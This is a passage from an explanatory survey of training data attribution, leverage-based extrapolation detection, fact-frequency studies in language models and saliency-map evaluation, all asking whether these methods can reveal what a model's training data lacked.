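Basu and colleagues tried two test images on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, and the correlations were below 0.15 for both. But the measured effects used to check the estimates were also unreliable. When they trained the network for two more passes over the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Removing a single training image would probably change it far less. The low correlations could therefore mean that the formula was wrong, or that there was no measurable effect to predict. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images instead. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also questions the procedures that researchers use to validate the method.

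Some of the disagreement arises because the damped formula, as Grosse and colleagues used it, estimates the effect of nudging the trained model instead of retraining it. Bae, Ng and colleagues worked out exactly what it describes in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped and fᵢ(θ) the model's output on training example i. The formula describes how a small extra weight ε on example z moves the minimum of

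(1/n) Σ D(fᵢ(θ), fᵢ(θˢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² + εL(z, θ).

D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far an output has moved. It is the loss at the new output minus the loss given by a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For half the squared error, this is half the squared change in the output. The second term penalises changes in the parameters, and λ is the damping. Neither term can be negative and both are zero at θˢ, so θˢ is a minimum when ε is zero, even if the original training was unfinished. This makes the derivation valid again. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped formula, which only approximated the old quantity, is then exact for this new one.

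Retraining from scratch without z has no such penalty on change and can produce a very different model. A low correlation with leave-one-out retraining therefore doesn't mean the formula is useless. A developer who plans to fine-tune the current model on a few extra examples may even prefer the formula. But someone deciding what data to collect for the next full training run needs to know what that run would produce, which the formula doesn't estimate.

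### Following the whole training run

Defenders of attribution have a good reply, which is to differentiate through the entire training run instead of assuming anything about where it ended. Suppose the model used example z at step t of T, with step size η. Leaving z out of that step changes the test loss by approximately

ηₜ · ∇L(z′, θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θₜ),

where I is the identity matrix. The two gradients also appear in TracIn, but each factor between them represents a later training step, which can shrink the effect of z. In a direction where the step size times the curvature is 0.01, each step keeps 99% of the effect, so 37% is left after 100 steps. Where it is 0.0001, 99% is left. The same example can therefore matter more or less depending on when the model saw it.

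Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced SOURCE in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). The method accounts for when an example appears in training and for changes in the step size. To save computation, it divides the run into a few segments. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE assumes the gradients and curvature have the same statistical properties throughout each segment.

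Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) has the most impressive results. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, their method's linear datamodeling score was close to 1.0, while the other methods often scored below 0.4. It predicted the retrained models' test losses almost exactly, as well as their order. Accuracy fell when they removed 20%, because the effect of changing the data is only approximately linear. These results show that attribution can predict retraining well for small changes. However, methods like MAGIC and SOURCE are hard to apply to many test cases at once, and a developer may want to make a larger change, such as doubling a subgroup's share of the data.

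Some of the remaining error arises because many of these formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train modern models with AdamW. AdamW adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum from one step to the next. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one training step. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates, which set the overall step size.

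| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The corrected formula is better everywhere, but it is still poor at high learning rates. Errors also build up over the steps that follow an example, so the scores are least reliable for examples seen early in a long run. Deng and colleagues estimated the size of these errors without retraining. Their estimates had rank correlations of 0.83–0.89 with the actual errors, so a developer could at least tell which scores to distrust. Their test is also easier for the formula than a comparison with full retraining, because it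 changes only one step.

### Removing the sentences that teach a rule or a fact

A high correlation on random subsets doesn't guarantee that a method can find the examples behind a particular ability. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by using retraining to establish which sentences a language model had learned from. They chose a rule of grammar or a set of facts, filtered out the relevant sentences, and trained one model with them and one without. They kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right. Then they ranked sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten they had filtered out.

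The GPT-2-type models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and another model was trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues compared TrackStar, plain gradient similarity and K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC. They searched samples of about 5 million sentences. To focus on the rule being tested, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer, such as "The boy hurt herself", from its influence on the right one. The table covers the 5.6-billion-token model and the Wikipedia model.

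| What the sentences teach | Accuracy with them | Accuracy without them | Best method's share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negative or similar context | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
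| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Among the attribution methods, K-FAC did best on all four rules of grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. The baseline, a keyword search called BM25, found sentences with reflexives perfectly, as expected, since the word itself is the clue. It equalled the best attribution method on questions and did worse on the rest, including facts. On facts, subtracting the score for the wrong answer left BM25 with little to match except the name of the right answer. It did substantially better without the subtraction.

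Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn to match "himself" to "boy". Among K-FAC's top ten results for facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the step that scales every gradient to the same length, since it gives a single name in a short text a lot of weight. A developer therefore cannot conclude that a fact is missing from the training data just because no text in the ranking states it.

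For each fact that the full model knew, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that contained both names in the fact. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name appeared in 30,000 or more sentences. This removed about 890,000 sentences from the openly licensed text and 2.3 million from Wikipedia, roughly 1% of each, but accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, respectively. The full model trained on openly licensed text knew 113 of the 601 facts tested, and the filtered model still got 61 of those right. It may have relied on spellings that the filter missed or on frequent names that remained, or it may have guessed well, because each question offered a fixed list of answers.

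The filtered model got 52 facts wrong that the full model had got right, but it also got 30 right that the full model had got wrong. For Wikipedia, the numbers were 261 and 158. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that filtering can remove a competing wrong answer. For example, a model that has hardly seen the word "Warsaw" is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once, so some of the changes in both directions are probably chance. If so, some of the 52 and 261 lost facts did not depend on the removed sentences, and no attribution method could have traced them there. The low figures for facts therefore reflect a noisy test as well as weak methods.

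The figures for grammar have a similar problem. In a check of 100 sentences, the filter for question order caught only 62% of the sentences it should have. Even a perfect attribution method would have scored roughly 62% on this test, so K-FAC's 50% is closer to the maximum possible score than it appears.

### When attribution methods disagree

If different methods gave similar rankings, a developer could worry less about which one to choose. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods that score training texts using gradients, the model's internal states, the similarity of embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and used each method to rank 1,000 training texts.

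Across models and tasks, rankings from different families had little in common. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two texts another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and embeddings. These figures may overstate agreement, because the researchers fitted a separate weight for each test case and the weight could be negative. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings would therefore predict each other perfectly.

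The methods seemed to respond to different kinds of similarity. Word matching often picked up repeated instructions in the prompts, while gradients and embeddings tended to group texts with similar tasks or types of answer. Schoenegger and Roth favour combining the methods, on the view that each captures a different aspect of influence. But they did not retrain any model without the top-ranked texts, so their results don't show which method, or which combination, correctly estimates the effect of the data.

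They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods had failed to support it. A developer who expects a shortage of data may do the same innocently, trying several methods and stopping at the first whose top-ranked examples fit that expectation. Choosing the method in advance would help, as would reporting all the methods tried. Retraining is a better safeguard because it can show that all of the methods were wrong.

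### Noise between runs and the effects of groups

Retraining can mislead too if the effect is small compared with the random variation between runs. Suppose that removing some data lowers the margin on a test case by 0.1, while repeated runs on identical data vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer who compares one run with the data and one without learns almost nothing. To reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.05, the developer would need 200 runs of each kind, since √(2 × 0.5²/200) = 0.05. This is why Ilyas and colleagues averaged 100 networks for each subset and Park and colleagues averaged five. For a large language model, even two full runs may be too expensive, so a developer who trusts only retraining may have to test a smaller model and assume that the result carries over.

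Leave-one-out scores also miss the combined effect of near-duplicates, which TracIn credits. Suppose a network gets a test image right only if its training data contain at least one of two near-identical photos. Removing either photo alone changes nothing, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. Adding them up suggests that removing both photos is harmless, when it causes an error.

A datamodel handles this case better. In a random half of the data, B is missing about half the time, and A makes a difference only then. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, each photo gets a coefficient of 0.5, so the datamodel correctly predicts a drop of 1 when both are gone. However, it wrongly predicts a drop of 0.5 when only one is gone.

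With ten such photos instead of two, training on random halves of the data misses most of the effect. At least one of the other nine is almost always present, so each photo's coefficient is only about 0.002, and the ten together appear to have an effect of 0.02 instead of 1. Smaller subsets would reveal more of the effect because they leave out the whole group more often. Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks on 10%, 20% and 75% of the data, and found that the best size depended on which removals they wanted to predict.

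Members of a subgroup in the training data usually teach the model much the same thing. Individual X-rays of women, for instance, could therefore have low scores even if removing or adding many at once would have a large effect. To test a suspected gap, a developer should change the number of cases from the whole subgroup and repeat the training often enough to tell the effect from noise.

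## Whether a ranking of existing data can reveal missing data

A developer must suspect a subgroup before changing how many cases it has. If the developer starts with only a failure and a trained model, attribution scores can't directly identify that subgroup, because they rank examples in the training set and a gap consists of examples missing from it. Some examples will rank highest even if nothing in the data resembles the failed case, so the developer has to infer the gap from the pattern of the existing examples.

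### One set of scores, three explanations

In the earlier example of nine 0s and one 1, the model predicted 0.1, and the influence function estimated that adding a second 1 would lower the loss on a test case of 1 by 0.081. If the 1s are real cases of a rare kind, adding more of them is sensible.

Suppose that every true value is 0 and an annotator typed 1 by mistake twice, once in the training data and once in the test set. All the scores stay the same, because the formula uses only the recorded values. They also stay the same if the 1s are due to chance. For example, the ten numbers might describe patients with identical records, one of whom returned to hospital, so that 0.1 is the best possible prediction. The table shows how a second 1 would change the loss measured against the truth.

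| What the 1s are | True loss before | True loss after adding a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values of a rare kind | 0.405 | 0.335 |
| Labelling errors (the true value is 0) | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Chance outcomes for one patient in ten | 0.045 | 0.048 |

The extra example helps only in the first row, and in the second it more than triples the loss.

The formula can also score an example that is not in the training set, as long as somebody writes it down. The obvious candidate is a copy of the failed case z′. The estimated effect of adding it is

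−(1/n) · ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z′, θ̂).

At a minimum where H has an inverse, this is never positive. The formula therefore implies that every error would shrink if the training data contained more cases like it with the same label, so it doesn't help identify which errors come from gaps.

### Patterns that resemble a gap

A few very influential examples suggest that relevant data are scarce, but a ranking with no strongly helpful example could mean either that the model saw nothing relevant or that it saw a great deal. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, the four remaining children dominated the ranking. If those four had been missing too, no examples would have stood out like that. Plentiful data can produce the same flat ranking. With 900 0s and 100 1s, the model still predicts 0.1, but the estimated effect of deleting one 1 drops from 0.081 to 0.00081. Grosse and colleagues likewise found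 no dominant passage behind answers that their language models had evidently learned.

When many majority examples push a prediction the wrong way, their combined influence also doesn't show whether data is missing. At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients add up to zero, so the influence scores for any test case do too, whether the model got it right or wrong. In the small example, the nine 0s contribute −0.009 each, which exactly cancels the 0.081 from the lone 1.

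The shape of the ranking is more informative. If the test case belongs to a rare group, a few training examples would strongly support its label and many would weakly oppose it. A wrong label on the test case can produce the same pattern, and so could a shortcut. If an annotator marks a healthy patient's X-ray as diseased, the many similar X-rays of healthy patients will all count against that label. If a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, the examples opposing the label of a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain would presumably include many healthy patients without drains, even if the data held plenty of sick patients without them.

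### Leverage: how firmly the data fix a prediction

Leverage measures how loosely the training data constrain the prediction for a new case, without ranking individual examples. It takes the gradient of the prediction f(x′) and multiplies it through the inverse Hessian by itself:

h(x′) = (1/n) · ∇f(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(x′).

The result is large if the prediction depends on parameters that few examples constrain. In linear regression, ∇f is the list of features x, and the formula becomes the leverage, h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where X stacks the features of the training examples. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Fadnavis, 2026) uses the fact that leverage governs how much predictions vary. If the linear rule is right and the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, the expected squared error on a new case is σ²(1 + h).

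Suppose a regression estimates how far a bird's weight is from the average, using two features that are each +1 or −1: webbed or unwebbed feet, and a water or land background. The training data are 100 photos. In 49 of them a web-footed bird is on water, in 49 an unwebbed bird is on land, and the two mismatched combinations have one photo each. Multiplying out gives

XᵀX = [100, 96; 96, 100] and (XᵀX)⁻¹ = (1/784) · [100, −96; −96, 100].

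For a web-footed bird on water, x = (1, 1) and h = (100 − 96 − 96 + 100)/784 = 1/98 ≈ 0.01. For a web-footed bird on land, x = (1, −1) and h = (100 + 96 + 96 + 100)/784 = 1/2. In the first case h is one divided by the number of matching photos (98), and in the second it is one divided by the number of mismatched photos (2). Adding eight mismatched photos, four of each kind, would reduce h for a web-footed bird on land from 0.5 to 0.1 and the expected squared error on such birds from 1.5σ² to 1.1σ².

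This makes leverage the signal that comes closest to identifying a gap, because it predicts the benefit of data that nobody has collected yet. It also doesn't use labels, so a wrong label on the test case can't distort it. But the benefit can be modest. In the example, a mismatched bird has 49 times the leverage of a matching one, but its expected error is only about 1.5 times as large, because most of the error is noise.

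Deciding what counts as high leverage is harder. The average leverage in the training data is the number of features divided by the number of examples, here 0.02. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (2022) describes a common rule that compares a new case with the highest leverage in the training data. That rule would not flag new mismatched birds, because the two already in the training data each have a leverage of 0.5.

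High leverage is not evidence of an error either. An X-ray in an unusual format may have high leverage even though the model's output for it is correct. Low leverage can be just as misleading, because leverage reflects only the differences that the model's features capture. In the ten-number example, every case has a leverage of 0.1, whether its value is 0 or 1.

If the training data contain no mismatched birds, XᵀX has no inverse and the leverage of such a bird is undefined. Adding a damping constant λ to the diagonal restores the inverse, but the leverage is then 2/λ, which depends on the developer's choice of λ. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, argue that this breakdown is the signal to look for. Their score drops the inverse and measures how much of the prediction's gradient lies in flat directions, along which the parameters can move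 with almost no effect on the training loss. The score would be √2 for a photo of a mismatched bird and 0 for a matching one.

Madras and colleagues tested this on celebrity portraits with planted gaps. In one training set, every man wore glasses and no woman did, so two of the four combinations were missing entirely. The resulting classifiers had error rates of at most 6% on portraits that fitted the pattern and at least 90% on the rest. They then checked whether their score was higher for the missing combinations, measured by AUROC:

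| Label and correlated attribute | Flat directions (loss gradient) | Flat directions (prediction gradient) | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Male, hat | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Attractive, glasses | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

These gaps were complete and caused nearly total failure, yet the better variant for each task was clearly useful in only two of the four tasks. In those two, the model's own confidence worked almost as well. The method was more successful at choosing new data. Starting from 20 labelled images of digits or clothing, Madras and colleagues repeatedly added the ten highest-scoring images from a random pool of 500 and retrained. This reduced error more than adding randomly chosen images did. The result is evidence that the score can find useful examples, though it concerns overall error rather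 than error on any particular group.

Many other methods try to isolate epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), this part shrank as the training set grew, while the uncertainty due to noise stayed about the same. But *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) gives an example in which a standard estimate of epistemic uncertainty was too low wherever the labels were noisy. A developer relying on such an estimate could overlook a gap in the subgroup with the noisiest labels.

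In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that a classifier need not learn what sets an unseen class apart. They trained a network on photos of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A score based on how far a photo's representation lay from those of the training classes separated the dogs from the familiar photos with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network gave dogs and cats similar representations, which barely revealed that dogs were missing from the training data.

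### Why a dictionary of features has no blank entries

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge for their method. If the model never learned a concept, its activations do not vary with that concept, so the autoencoder cannot capture it.

A text about a concept missing from the training data still activates features for other concepts. For example, Luo and colleagues trained a language model on text up to 1913, so its training data contained nothing about transistors. A description of a transistor would probably activate whatever features the model has for electricity, metals and telegraphs. A developer inspecting the list of active features would see several sensible ones and nothing to indicate that a feature for transistors was missing.

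A concept can also be missing from the list even though the model represents it. The autoencoder may have been trained on too few texts about the concept, or the concept may have been too rare to get one of the limited number of features. A developer could check for this by measuring reconstruction error on texts about the concept, which should be high. This check is unreliable when the model itself lacks the concept, because the autoencoder may reconstruct the activations well from features for related concepts, such as electricity and metals. To find that kind of gap, the developer needs a list of expected concepts from another source, such as a textbook index or a catalogue of diseases, and has to test the model on each.

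### How often a language model has seen a fact

Such lists exist for facts, and researchers can compare a model's answers with how often each fact appears in its training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mentioned both the main subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The large language model BLOOM-176B correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same upward trend across languages and at several stages of training.

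Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could see the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't harder in themselves. They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many documents. The deletion removed about 30% of the training text and shortened training accordingly, so some of the fall may have had other causes. The document counts are also rough, since a manual check found that only a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question. The models are old, and the newer ones that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts they were asked about.

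Developers who use someone else's model usually cannot count documents in its training data, because the data is secret. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the counts from the model's representations. For a relation such as "is the lead singer of", they used eight examples to fit a single linear map from the representation of the subject (John Lennon) to that of the answer (The Beatles). They then tested whether the map gave the same answers as the model, and whether using it to edit the subject's representation could change the model's answer to a chosen alternative.

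The second test almost always succeeded for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together often enough, which meant an average of about 1,000 times per pair for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 for a smaller one. Merullo and colleagues used these measurements to predict how often a term appeared in the training text. For relations left out of the fitting, about 70% of predictions for answer terms were within a factor of ten of the true count. Predictions based on the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer were hardly better than guessing the average.

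This is a surprising amount of information to recover from a trained model, but it is too coarse to diagnose a gap. From measurements on another model, the method predicted 974,550 occurrences of the constellation Boötes, when the true number was 2,817. It predicted 5,826 occurrences of Princess Diana when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, but the true number was 27,094. Its predictions of how often a subject and its answer appeared together, the count that Kandpal and colleagues linked to accuracy, were barely better than guessing the average. Merullo and colleagues left out terms and pairs that appeared once or never, so their results don't show whether the method can distinguish a rare fact from an absent one.

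Another indirect source is the list of tokens that developers often publish with a model, because the usual way of building this list merges frequent combinations of characters first. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) proposes using the list to estimate how common each token is in the hidden text. These estimates could show that a language or technical field is scarce, but not whether the text ever connects Dante with Florence.

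Even an exact count would leave some doubt, because a model can get a fact right without the sentences that seem to teach it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and repeated a short stretch of training from just before the models had learned certain facts, this time replacing every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always choosing the most common answer. Earlier training had also included such documents, which may explain part of the remaining accuracy. Only replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer stopped the models from learning the facts, and that meant changing between 17% and 44% of the documents.

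Missing data caused failures in an experiment by Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued training an English model on Persian text after removing every sentence that named the subjects of 500 facts. Most of the facts that the model knew in English did not carry over to Persian. Facts about Iranian and other Persian-related subjects, which are much rarer in English text, hardly carried over. An easy test can hide such a gap. The model seemed to know considerably more when the wrong answers were chosen at random, since it could often guess that somebody with a Persian name was born in an Iranian city.

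### Rules learned without direct examples

The clearest cases of models succeeding without direct examples come from grammar. In earlier experiments, language models learned grammatical rules after researchers had filtered out the sentences that directly illustrated them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated what the models had learned from instead. For 15 rules, they used influence functions to rank 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by how much each supported a small model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. They set aside the direct examples and kept the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data.

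One rule concerned sentences such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", in which "themselves" must agree with "patients" rather than the nearer "couch". One influential indirect example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has a subject and a reflexive pronoun but no intervening clause, so a count of sentences with the full construction would have missed it.

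Dai and colleagues then retrained the models from scratch without the 60,000 sentences. For all 15 rules and all five starting models, accuracy fell more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44. For the five rules with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples reduced accuracy less than removing the 60,000 indirect ones. Direct examples made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall.

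This also helps explain why Sindlinger and colleagues found so many influential sentences without the property they were looking for. If the model can learn to handle a kind of sentence from other sentences, its absence from the training data isn't a gap by the definition used here.

The experiment used models with only 67 million parameters, and Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples had slipped past their filters. Accuracy generally fell most on rules that the models had barely learned, where it may depend on quirks of the test sentences. An exception was a rule about the word "only". The models scored 82% on it, but removing the indirect examples lowered accuracy by 42 points more than removing random ones did, so a good score can depend on a small share of the data. Dai and colleagues only removed sentences, and it remains untested whether adding more of the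 influential kind would teach the models the rules they got wrong.

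## Whether explanations lead people to the true cause

With saliency maps, slices and attribution scores, a person still has to look at some images or texts and decide what the training data lacked. Researchers can measure how often people get this right by planting a fault in a model or by testing people's guesses on new data. The results are mostly discouraging, although some faults are much easier to find than others.

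### How saliency maps work

A saliency map rates each part of an input by its effect on the model's output. The simplest kind uses the input gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the model's score for a class, such as "horse", and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. A pixel stands out if changing it slightly would change S a lot.

Because the gradient describes only small changes, it can miss a feature that matters. Suppose the score depends on one pixel, rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel's value goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the pixel is the only reason for the score. The method of integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, and averaging the gradient along a straight line to the real input x:

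IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ at the points x̄ + α(x − x̄), for α from 0 to 1.

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the pixel scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. However, the score depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, even if the model relies on a black mark.

Grad-CAM makes a heat map from the last convolutional layer of an image network. The layer's activations form a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image one pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the grid's cells, adds the weighted grids and keeps the positive values. The heat map is blurry because the grids often have only 7 × 7 cells.

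A map that highlights a chest drain is evidence only that something in that part of the image affects the model's score. A developer would still have to count drains in the training data to learn whether they are more common in images that show the disease, and retrain the model to learn whether adding images with only one of the two would help.

### A source tag in photographs of horses

The best-known success of saliency maps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photos of everyday objects. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Both were accurate on horses. The researchers made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the neurons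 of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels.

The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the other classifier's maps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a tag naming their source. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photos were collected automatically from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often had a copyright watermark. The organisers and participants of the competition that used this dataset had overlooked the tags for years.

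Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the explanation by editing images. Cutting the tag out of a horse photo greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This is strong evidence that the classifier relied on the tag.

As with the chest drains, a count would have shown no shortage of horse photos without the tag, since about four-fifths of them had none. Adding more of these would have left the tag as good a sign of a horse as before. The data lacked tagged photos of other things, and a developer could have solved the problem by adding some or by cropping the tags out.

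Looking at thousands of maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a method that groups them. It computes a map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and clusters them by similarity. For horses, the clusters showed four strategies: recognising a horse and rider, recognising hurdles and other riding equipment, finding the tag in upright photos, and finding the tag in wide photos.

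SpRAy also uncovered a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network required square images, so the researchers had padded the photos at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a clue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. This shortcut came from the padding rather than from a photographer or annotator, so inspecting the original photos would not have revealed it.

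### Looking for the cause in the training images

The source tag was visible in the photos examined. A model that relies on a tag can also fail because the tag is missing, and an ordinary saliency map may then have nothing to highlight.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to the training photos of sheep but not to those of cows. The resulting network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep when applied to one of these errors, giving no hint that the red squares in the training photos were the cause.

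Their solution was to compute a saliency map for the training images instead. They first scored each training example z by how closely its gradient pointed in the same direction as that of the failed case z′. They then measured how the score would change with each pixel of the training image x:

saliency = ∇ₓ cos(∇L(z′, θ̂), ∇L(z, θ̂)).

The inner gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and the outer one is with respect to the pixels. The top-ranked training images showed sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. A developer could infer that the network needed sheep without squares, even though the training data contained none to rank.

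Bacha and George also tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered on CIFAR-10, the set of small photos. They took a training image, kept the top-scoring 20% of its pixels, replaced the rest with an average colour and trained the network on the altered image for one step. This reduced the loss on the related test image by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.083. The finding supports the maps, but a single step is much weaker evidence than full retraining. The researchers also did not test whether other people could find the red square without knowing about it beforehand.

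Ordinary maps can sometimes reveal a clue that is absent from the image. In an exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to rely on a marker in one corner. Its accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without. On images without the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for an input-gradient map. The brightest point was rarely there for a network trained without the marker. So the result for one absent clue may not apply to another, and a developer who saw a map highlight an empty corner might well dismiss it as an error in the map.

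### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Some saliency maps look convincing even when the model has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checks whether the maps change. The second trains a network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. The network with shuffled labels can memorise its training data, but there is no real relationship between images and labels for it to learn. If the two sets of maps look the same, they can't be evidence of what the properly trained network learned from the labelled data.

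Maps from the input gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. With integrated gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for or against the answer, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were random. A developer judging by eye could therefore mistake these maps for evidence of what the network had learned.

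Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. Later experiments with planted faults showed that a map can depend on the model and still fail to reveal why the model makes errors.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network still gave the matching animal's label 97% of the time. They compared 15 kinds of saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using a visual similarity score where 1 means identical. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08, so most methods revealed this large and obvious shortcut.

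The explanation maps were much less useful for detecting wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared the maps for the same training image with the right label and with a wrong one. For every method, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. The maps highlighted much the same parts of a bird whether or not it was labelled correctly.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photos, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rated the model trained on wrong labels lower, with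 medians of 1 or 2, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

### Faults that nobody has announced

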